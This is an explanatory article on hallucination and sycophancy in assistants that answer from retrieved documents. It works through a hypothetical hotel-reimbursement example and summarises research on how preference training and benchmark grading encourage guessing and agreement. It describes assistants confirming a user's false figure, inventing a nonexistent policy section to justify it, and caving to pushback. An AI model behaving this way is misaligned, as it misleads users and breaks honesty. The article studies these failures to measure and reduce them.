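# Hallucination and sycophancy in AI assistants that answer from retrieved documents

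## How a retrieval-grounded assistant works and the two ways it can mislead

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a language model that receives documents from a search step and is asked to answer from them. ChatGPT and Claude work this way when they search the web, as do many assistants that companies run over their own manuals and staff rules. Without documents, a language model answers from its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can reproduce from the numerical weights set during training. That knowledge ends at a certain date, has gaps on rare facts and excludes nearly all private information. Developers therefore add documents to the model's input so that the answer depends on them instead of on memory. This dependence is called grounding.

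An assistant that answers from retrieved documents can still give false answers. It may state something that no document supports and the user never suggested, which is called hallucination, or adopt a user's mistaken belief that the documents contradict, which is called sycophancy. Supplying the right document removes much of the need to guess, but it does not settle how the assistant will respond when the user disputes that document. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, attribute this difficulty partly to preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer or that a model predicting their ratings scores highly. Such training favours responses that fit the user's stance, which conflicts with staying faithful to the evidence when the user disputes it.

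A hypothetical example shows both failures. A company's travel policy limits hotel reimbursement to $180 a night, and an employee asks the company's assistant how much a room may cost.

### From question to cited answer

The assistant first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the model searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. A question about a private company's hotel limit calls for a search.

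The model then writes a search query, because a user's message seldom makes a good one. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" to a search provider, review the results, and then send "CHS-114 conference 2025". Saved memories can also shape the query. For example, a user who once mentioned being vegan may get a search for vegan restaurants after asking only for restaurants nearby. A mistaken belief can enter the query in the same way. For the employee, a neutral query would be something like "travel policy hotel limit per night".

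Retrieval finds candidate pages or passages, and ranking orders them by likely usefulness. If an old edition of the travel policy or a page about meal allowances ranks above the passage with the current hotel limit, that passage may never reach the model, and no later step will make up for its absence.

The selected passages go into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result enters the context window, the text a model can take in at once. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs code that filters the results. In both cases, the documents can easily be longer than the question. Anthropic's sample response to a question about the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date lists 6,039 input tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The model can search and read repeatedly,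 typically one to three times for a single fact and ten or more times for a comparison.

The model then generates its answer token by token, with each new token depending on the whole prompt and the answer so far. Citations link parts of the answer to sources. In Anthropic's format, each citation includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text, so a reader can check the claim. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and see whether it supports the answer. A link to the travel policy looks the same whether the answer says "$250" or "$180". Researchers therefore score citations separately, by citation recall (the share of statements that their citations fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that contribute support).

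### One stream of text

A chat window shows the user's message and the sources in separate places, but the model receives both in a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", in which special control tokens mark where each speaker begins and ends. The developer's instructions, the passage from the travel policy and the employee's message are all part of that sequence, as are the labels that separate them.

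Training can teach a model to treat the labelled stretches differently, but the architecture doesn't guarantee any of them priority. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this point about attacks that hide commands inside documents. It says that a language model has no separate categories internally for data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". The same is true of facts. The $180 in the policy and the $250 in an employee's message are both figures that occur earlier in the sequence, and the model must have learned which one should determine the answer.

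*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. The questions came with statements endorsing a right or wrong option, attributed to either the user or a document, and the study used regression to estimate how strongly each source moved the answers. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 pairings of model and question set, and on average the user's influence was about 0.9 times the document's. The ratio was about 0.85 when the statements were bare assertions of an answer. When the statements fitted the context of the question, it rose to 0.97 on one question set and 0.99 on the other, so it made almost no difference whether a statement was attributed to the user or a document. The models came from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families,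 which are well behind current ones, and the "documents" were short artificial assertions with far fewer signs of being documents than a real policy page has.

### Where the false content comes from

Suppose first that the search fails and the model receives the employee's neutral question without any documents. The assistant replies that hotels are reimbursable up to $200 a night. The figure is plausible because many companies have a similar limit, but neither a document nor the employee supplied it. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that the assistant presents as fact and that came from neither the documents nor the user. Definitions vary, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject reserve the word for confident or plausible errors. The assistant should have abstained, either by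 declining to answer or by telling the employee that the available sources do not settle the question.

With the policy in the prompt, the same neutral question gets the correct answer, $180, and a citation to the right passage.

Now the employee writes, "I'm sure the limit is $250. Can you confirm?" The policy is still in the prompt, but the assistant confirms $250, a figure it took from the employee's message rather than invented. This is a belief-aligned error, a wrong answer that matches the one the user stated. User pressure is anything in a message that pushes towards an answer without giving evidence for it, such as the employee's certainty, an expression of doubt or an appeal to authority. Pressure can also come after the assistant has answered. An assistant that correctly answers $180 may switch when the employee objects. Researchers call the share of answers that change after such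 a challenge the flip rate.

The match alone does not prove sycophancy, since the model might have answered $250 anyway. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as movement towards the user's mistaken and unsupported belief, relative to the answer the model would otherwise give. The model answered $180 to the neutral version of the question, so the employee's remark changed the answer.

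A fourth answer combines the two failures. The assistant replies that $250 is correct because section 4.2 of the policy allows a higher rate in expensive cities, but the policy has no such section. The assistant took the figure from the employee and made up the clause, so the reply has a sycophantic conclusion and a hallucinated justification. It is also likely to do more harm than plain agreement, because an employee who began with a hunch now has a section number to show the finance department. A test that looks only for unsupported statements would miss the sycophancy, and a test that only compares the answer with the user's belief would miss the hallucination.

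### Supported by the source and true of the world

Suppose now that the policy text is out of date: the company raised the limit from $180 to $200 last week, but the search index still holds the old version. An assistant that answers $180 is wrong, even though it reports its source faithfully. If it guessed $200, it would be correct, but nothing in the retrieved text would support the answer. Grounding makes an answer agree with the documents, so the answer is only as accurate as they are.

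An employee who insists on a different figure may also be right, perhaps because they have seen a newer memo. Because good evidence can support a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can happen to be right, Shapira and his co-authors judge a change of answer by the support available when the model makes it, whatever later turns out to be true. If the employee pastes in a memo that shows its date and sets a new limit, adopting the new figure is warranted updating, meaning that the new information is good enough to justify the change. "I'm sure" is much weaker evidence, though it may still count for something.

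Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, start from the premise that a user's opinion is a piece of evidence, so that only the shift beyond a rational update counts as sycophancy. Their standard is Bayes' rule, which computes how far a probability should move when evidence arrives. Some invented numbers show how it applies. Take $180 and $250 as the only candidates, and let the policy text leave a 2% chance that the true limit is $250, perhaps because of a revision that the index lacks. An employee would claim $250 with a probability of 60% if that were the limit, and of 5% if it were not. After the claim, the probability of $250 is

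(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.20

The claim has made $250 ten times as likely as before, which is reason enough for the assistant to mention that the policy may have changed. But $180 is still four times as likely as $250, so confirming $250 would be sycophantic because it would shift the answer further than the evidence warrants.

Atwell and colleagues isolate the user's effect by presenting the same opinion once as an unnamed third party's and once as the user's own, then measuring how much further the assistant's answer moves towards the opinion when it is the user's. The comparison works best when both people would be equally well informed. An employee, for example, may know more about their employer's rules than a stranger does, and then some of the extra movement is reasonable.

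### What experts count as sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for much more than adopting a false figure. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours they cover by what the model accommodates and how openly it does so. The numbers in brackets show how many papers cover each kind, and a paper can cover several.

| | User's factual claims | User's opinions and values | User's traits and abilities | User's emotions |
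|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Contradicts a correct answer in the direction of the user's error (44) | Adopts or validates the user's opinion or moral stance (30) | Praises the user or the user's work (12) | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) |
| Implicit | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) | Frames or selects evidence in the user's favour (16) | Lowers standards or shows deference (1) | Comforts, or avoids unwelcome feedback (5) |

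Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers with publications on sycophancy or related topics, most of them academics. Among the respondents, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, and 88.7% that preference training is its main cause. They also rated 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback had the highest mean rating, at 2.13. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, deferential language 0.21, and mirroring the user's style −0.27.

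Individual experts rated the behaviours very differently. Reliability for a single rater was only 0.184, meaning that less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours. Reliability for the average of all 106 raters was 0.960, but averaging that many noisy ratings produces a high figure even without consensus. The experts' average rating was within 0.15 of neutral for a model that moves from an incorrect to a correct position after pushback. The item did not specify whether the user had offered any reason, so raters could not tell whether the model had good grounds to change its position or simply gave in and happened to be right.

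Factual sycophancy is the form that matters most for an assistant that answers from documents, so "sycophancy" alone will mean this form from here on. Anyone can check $180 and $250 against the travel policy, but the policy offers no standard for judging whether a compliment is excessive. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) therefore measures flattery separately, and finds that most of it exaggerates the quality of users' work. Moral validation is another distinct form. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, list endorsing a user's conduct in a personal conflict among the many things researchers have measured under the name "sycophancy", and a document search seldom settles who was in the right. Pooling such measures can mislead. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model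 covered by SycEval, which tests yielding to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic covered by ELEPHANT, which tests social validation.

This restriction can miss replies that mislead without saying anything false. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) objects to definitions that depend on factual error. It proposes three conditions instead: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, which includes correcting false premises. This rule has been tested only in a pilot on 48 items, but it catches a case that a search for wrong figures would miss. An employee mentions a $250 room, "within the limit, of course", and asks how to file the receipt. The assistant explains the form but doesn't correct the mistake about the limit. Every sentence in the reply is true, but the employee is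 still $70 a night out of pocket. Only 11 of the 70 papers in Ye and colleagues' review cover this silent kind of agreement, while 44 cover open capitulation, so most of what researchers know about factual sycophancy concerns answers that state the user's error outright.

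## Formal arguments about why models fabricate and why they agree

Most theoretical work attributes the two failures to different causes. Models fabricate when they lack knowledge, and they keep doing so because tests reward guessing. They agree with users because training turns people's preferences into a reward. If this is right, a retrieved document should help much more when the assistant doesn't know the hotel limit than when the employee disputes it. A rival theory treats both failures as the same mathematical problem.

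### Facts without a pattern

Developers build an assistant by first fitting a model to a vast body of text (pretraining) and then training it to answer questions helpfully (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

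The proof links generating statements to classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random, and the task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of possible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

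error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and δ measures miscalibration.

The model can fail the test by accepting false statements or by rejecting true ones. If it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them more than a tenth of the time. If a tenth of the true text falls below the threshold, a calibrated model also puts about a tenth of its own output there. True statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, so nearly all of that tenth is false. The share of errors accepted plus the share of true text rejected is twice the misclassification rate, because errors and true statements each make up half the test.

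The calibration gap δ is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, since a model with a large gap could fit the text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of the training text.

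Misclassification is rare when the data follow a pattern, as in spelling, but common for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. For these facts, the bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in a pile of obituaries occur only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further obituaries will probably be new.

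With N training examples, the bound says that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about 1.5 points if N is a hundred million, but nearly 12 points if N is a million. A singleton rate of 20% in the larger dataset therefore implies errors on at least 18% of birthday questions, minus a correction for the model's miscalibration. A company's hotel limit is harder than any of these birthdays because the policy never appeared in the training text.

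Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of this theory in 2024, which did not include prompts or define truth beyond the training distribution. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, and it counts any plausible falsehood as an error. Its general theorem therefore covers both the $250 that the assistant copied from the employee and the $200 that it invented. Only the part about rare facts is specific to missing information.

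### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. A right-or-wrong test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

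They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model's best answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t. The two pt terms cancel and leave p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

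For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) An assistant that is 80% sure of the hotel limit has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A right-or-wrong test would have given it 0.7 points on average for guessing. If the assistant is only 30% sure that the limit is $200, the expected score for guessing is −1.8.

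Stating the threshold matters because a lawyer and a quiz player want different ones. A model given the threshold can serve both well. Without it, the model has to compromise between answering too much and too little.

This part of the theory, which concerns incentives, shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not how strongly benchmark scores shape the training of any particular assistant. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite work in which post-training reduced hallucinations. The rule also assumes that a model's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. Their paper reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

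### What raters prefer

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters will choose. If raters tend to choose answers that match the user's beliefs, the reward model will tend to score those answers higher, and an assistant trained to get high scores will tend to give them.

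*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

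The same study tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

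Using that preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced some forms of sycophancy, but using it for reinforcement learning increased others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preferences cannot be its only source.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, makes the preference explanation look even weaker. The researchers graded answers in three preference datasets by how far they validated the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

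Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. It was 14.5 points in hh-rlhf and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena for valid factual claims, but 9.8 and 7.8 for contested ones. Raters do nothing wrong when they reward agreement with correct users, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model trained on their choices could still learn that agreement in general is rewarded. They audited the labels but didn't train a model on them, so they don't know how far this happens.

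Automated judges can also push models toward agreement. When the Meta team asked Claude Opus to write a grading guide for "social harmony", the guide rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small Llama model using guides for 20 such values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the guides emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. However, these values were selected because they seemed likely to produce a gap, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

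### How optimisation amplifies a preference

A slight tilt in the reward can become a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training). Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training looks for high reward but pays a price, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The best compromise is

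π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. (The paper uses β for the inverse quantity and writes exp(βr).)

Now let A(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and write w(y) for exp(r(y)/β). The probability of agreement after training is the average of A × w under the starting model, divided by the average of w, which is Z. Subtracting the original probability, the average of A, gives

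change in agreement = (E[A × w] − E[A] × E[w]) / Z = Cov(A, w) / Z

Z is always positive, so agreement grows exactly when it covaries positively with the reward weight across the starting model's answers.

Suppose the employee has insisted on $250, and the starting model answers $180 with probability 0.8 and $250 with probability 0.2. Raters slightly prefer to see the employee confirmed, so $250 has a reward of 1 and $180 a reward of 0. With β = 1, training multiplies the probability of $250 by e, about 2.72, and leaves that of $180 as it was. The new probability of $250 is

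(0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.40

Agreement has doubled, although training added no information about hotels. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², about 7.39, and agreement reaches 65%. If the reward is instead higher for $180 by the same margin, agreement falls to 8% with β = 1. The same training procedure can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, which may help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results.

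Average rewards don't always determine whether optimisation increases or decreases agreement. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, unusually persuasive, earns 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, and under weak optimisation (β = 10) agreement falls. But under stronger optimisation (β = 1), the average weight is about 2.91 for agreeing answers and 2.72 for corrections, so the rare persuasive answer makes agreement rise. An assistant that backs up $250 with an invented section 4.2 might produce such an answer.

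Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average reward whenever the average log-odds of choosing them are positive. Raters may choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder or because they share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when users rate answers to their own messages, as when an employee clicks "thumbs up" on a reply confirming their own figure. The Meta study has one result consistent with this. For invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own messages, and 3.4 in hh-rlhf, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this result to test the conjecture.

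To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers endorsing the error and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so these reward models favoured correction more often than not. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The paper also notes that OpenAI blamed a failure in a deployed model, the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, on too much weight being given to short-term preference signals.

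### What a document should change

A document containing the $180 limit supplies the knowledge whose absence leads to fabrication, so the model only has to find the figure in the text instead of having memorised an arbitrary fact. The document does not change a reward model that has already learned to favour agreement. Retrieval should therefore sharply reduce fabrication on neutral questions, but remove a smaller share of the belief-aligned errors that occur when users push a wrong answer.

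Both halves of the prediction have exceptions. Kalai and colleagues stress that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to find a confident answer. Retrieval also doesn't help with some errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

But a clear document can make agreement less likely to grow. If the model can only agree with the user or correct them, the change in agreement is proportional to the product of the starting probabilities of agreeing and correcting. Shapira and colleagues point out that this product is close to zero when the starting model is confident regardless of what the user believes. If the policy text lowers the starting probability of answering $250 from 20% to 1%, the reward gap in the example raises it only to 2.7% at β = 1.

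That protection is limited because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor however low they start. At β = 0.2 the factor is about 148, which raises a 1% probability of agreement to 60%. The protection also depends on the starting model remaining confident when the prompt contains the employee's objection as well as the policy.

Documents could change the reward if raters had them at hand. The crowd-workers in the study by Sharma and colleagues had no internet access or fact-checking tools, and they chose truthful answers less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A rater with the travel policy open would find it much easier to reject $250. The prediction is therefore strongest for assistants whose preference training mostly used conversations without sources, or with sources that raters didn't check.

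### One problem or two

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that hallucination and sycophancy are mathematically the same failure. In both, they say, a model pursues a proxy that it cannot tell apart from the real goal. The proxy is agreement in sycophancy, and fluency or confidence in hallucination.

Their model of sycophancy has two actions, agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting them. Agreement earns approval with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. The learner doesn't estimate these separately. It assumes that if agreement earns approval with probability θ, honesty must earn it with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which people approve of both. If the learner agrees a fraction q of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

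θ = q × p_S + (1 − q) × (1 − p_H)

It then agrees if θ is above 0.5 and corrects if θ is below 0.5.

Suppose that honesty earns approval with probability p_H = 0.8 and agreement with probability p_S = 0.6. A learner that estimated the two separately would choose honesty. A learner that uses the single scale estimates θ = 0.6 if it always agrees, and so goes on agreeing, but estimates θ = 0.2 if it always corrects, and so goes on correcting. If it starts out agreeing more than three quarters of the time (q > 0.75), it keeps agreeing, even though honesty would earn more approval. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5.

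To cover hallucination, Xu and colleagues replace agreement with a fluent falsehood and honesty with a truthful answer that may be less fluent or may admit uncertainty. The equations stay the same, so every result carries over. However, the paper's two experiments test only sycophancy and strategic deception, not hallucination. In the sycophancy experiment, six models, including GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3-235B, repeatedly chose between "AGREE" and "CORRECT" in reply to a user who was always wrong. Their prompts included a record of which choices had earned approval. Their behaviour broadly followed the predicted regions, including the one where both agreeing and correcting can persist. But their instructions were to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score", and they learned from that record without any change to their weights.

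The substitution also leaves out the cause that Kalai and colleagues put first, which is that the model may not have the correct answer. In the sycophancy game, the learner always has the correct answer and only has to choose it. An assistant without the travel policy doesn't have the $180 figure, so its best truthful answer is that it doesn't know. Retrieving the policy supplies the figure, and a specific figure with a citation can sound as confident as a guess. When the employee disputes the policy, the assistant already has the figure. The shared equations don't represent this difference, but it is the reason to expect retrieval to work better against fabrication than against sycophancy.

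Xu and colleagues propose remedies general enough to cover both cases. Developers can change the rewards so that truthful answers earn approval more than half the time and false ones less than half. They can also shape the model through its training data, architecture or internal circuits, so that it cannot learn to treat the proxy as the goal. But changing the rewards requires a way to recognise bad answers, and the available methods recognise different things.

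Penalising errors comes closest to a remedy for both fabrication and agreement. A grader with the correct limit, $180, can deduct three points for either $200 or $250, wherever the figure came from. This discourages agreement only if the test includes users who insist on wrong answers. It also depends on the model's confidence after reading the user's message. In the Bayesian example from the previous section, the employee's claim justified about 20% confidence in $250, far below the threshold for answering, t = 0.75. A model that gave the claim too much weight might be 80% confident, in which case the same rule would favour answering $250.

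Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that lowers the reward only for answers that endorse a false claim, by just enough to keep training from making them more common. In the two-answer example, the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at its original 20%. To apply it, a developer must detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. A neutral question contains no false claim to endorse, so the penalty has no effect on an invented figure of $200.

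Repeating a question is a much better check for fabrication than for sycophancy. When asked for a birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, and such inconsistency is a useful warning of fabrication. But an employee who asks three times whether the limit is $250 may get the same wrong confirmation each time. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that if a chatbot selects evidence to fit the user's hypothesis, and the user takes it for an independent sample, even a perfectly rational user grows more confident with every exchange without getting any closer to the truth.

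An experiment tested the idea on 557 people, who had to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers with help from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers were even. When the chatbot showed random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% of participants discovered it, compared with 5.9% under the chatbot's default behaviour.

Penalizing agreement more heavily may also have a drawback that penalizing fabrication doesn't. In their paper on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues found that weights supporting deference to users also help models accept corrections from reliable sources. A model trained never to give way on $180 might keep answering $180 even after the employee pastes in the memo that changed the figure.

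## How the two failures are scored and told apart

An answer of $250 is equally wrong whether the assistant invented the figure or took it from the employee. To tell which happened, researchers need to know what the documents support and what the assistant would have answered if the employee had expressed no belief. Most tests check only one of these. Hallucination scores compare an answer with its sources, while sycophancy scores compare two answers to the same question.

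### Checking claims and citations

One reply can mix supported and unsupported statements, so graders usually split it into claims and check each one against the retrieved text. For example, "Hotels are reimbursable up to $180 a night, and managers can approve more" contains two claims. The checker may be a person, a language model, or an entailment model, which is a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The score is the share of claims that the retrieved text supports.

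*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of these methods, lists several weak points. Some methods treat every sentence as a single claim, so a half-true sentence gets one verdict. Methods that split sentences into smaller claims depend on splitting them correctly. Many also check whether the statements in an answer are supported but not whether the answer includes everything it should. An assistant that gives one supported sentence about hotels can get a perfect score while omitting an exception that the employee needed.

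ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues released in 2023, sets the standard rules for scoring citation recall and precision. For recall, graders judge whether a statement's cited passages together support it. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) notes that partial support counts as no support. For precision, graders score each citation separately. A citation fails if its passage doesn't support the statement on its own and the remaining citations support the statement just as well. If a statement is unsupported, all its citations fail.

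Suppose the assistant makes three statements with four citations. It gives the $180 limit and cites the hotel page, which contains it. It gives the meal allowance and cites both the meals page, which contains the figure, and the hotel page, which doesn't mention meals. It also states that managers can approve higher rates and cites the hotel page, which has no such rule. Two of the three statements have full support, so citation recall is 67%. Two of the four citations help support their statements, so citation precision is 50%.

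These measures don't show where an error came from. If the assistant confirms $250 and cites the policy, the statement fails just as an invented $200 would. The measures also ignore omissions, so the reply that discussed filing a receipt but left the employee's mistake uncorrected could score 100% on both.

### Separating errors from abstentions

"I don't know" and "$200" are both failures to answer $180, but only "$200" misleads the employee. Many researchers count them together. In the audit of 91 papers by Kim and colleagues, 35% reserved "hallucination" for confident or plausible errors, 40% used it for any factual error, 21% for output unfaithful to a source, and 4% for output that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done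 so in their own work.

The team then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using factual questions without documents and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model got a question wrong, they tried paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion, because the model evidently had the fact but failed to use it. If every version produced a confident error, they called it a confabulation. If no version produced the right answer but at least one response admitted uncertainty, they labelled the question "expressed uncertainty" and did not count it as hallucination.

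Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty, and these gave their highest average scores to the questions labelled as expressed uncertainty. A detector can therefore look effective largely by flagging questions on which the model would admit doubt anyway. When the labelling included an instruction that invited "I don't know", these methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. Among the errors they detected, they corrected about 30% of semantic illusions but no more than 4% of confabulations. Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. This fits the idea that rephrasing a question cannot supply a missing fact, but it also shows that outside knowledge often fails to include that fact.

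The labels weaken the finding about detectors because they apply to questions rather than single replies. A question counts as uncertain if the model hedges on any version of it, even when its original reply was a confident error. Adding the one instruction that invited "I don't know" cut the confabulation share of wrong answers from 36% to 4% and raised the uncertain share from 2% to 32%. For a deployed assistant, it makes more sense to grade the reply the employee received as correct, wrong or an abstention.

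### What a flip rate measures

A flip rate includes answers that would have changed without any challenge, because models choose their words partly at random. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore ran every conversation twice. Both versions contained the question, the model's answer and a request to answer again, but only one included a line of pushback. The effect of that line is

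(flip rate with the pushback) − (flip rate with the pushback deleted)

About 760,000 such replays covered eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the harder arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers without any pushback, and an ordinary flip rate would have counted all of these as sycophancy.

Even with this control, the ranking of models depends on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang used 240 moral dilemmas to compare users who stated the opposite opinion with users who disputed the answer without offering another. Model rankings were similar across different wordings of the opinion (an average correlation of 0.82) and across different polite disputes (0.88), but rankings under opinions were almost uncorrelated with rankings under disputes (−0.01). A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 percentage points and Haiku 4.5 by 13.1,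 while a hedged dispute moved them by 4.7 and 21.7. The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so these figures do not measure factual sycophancy.

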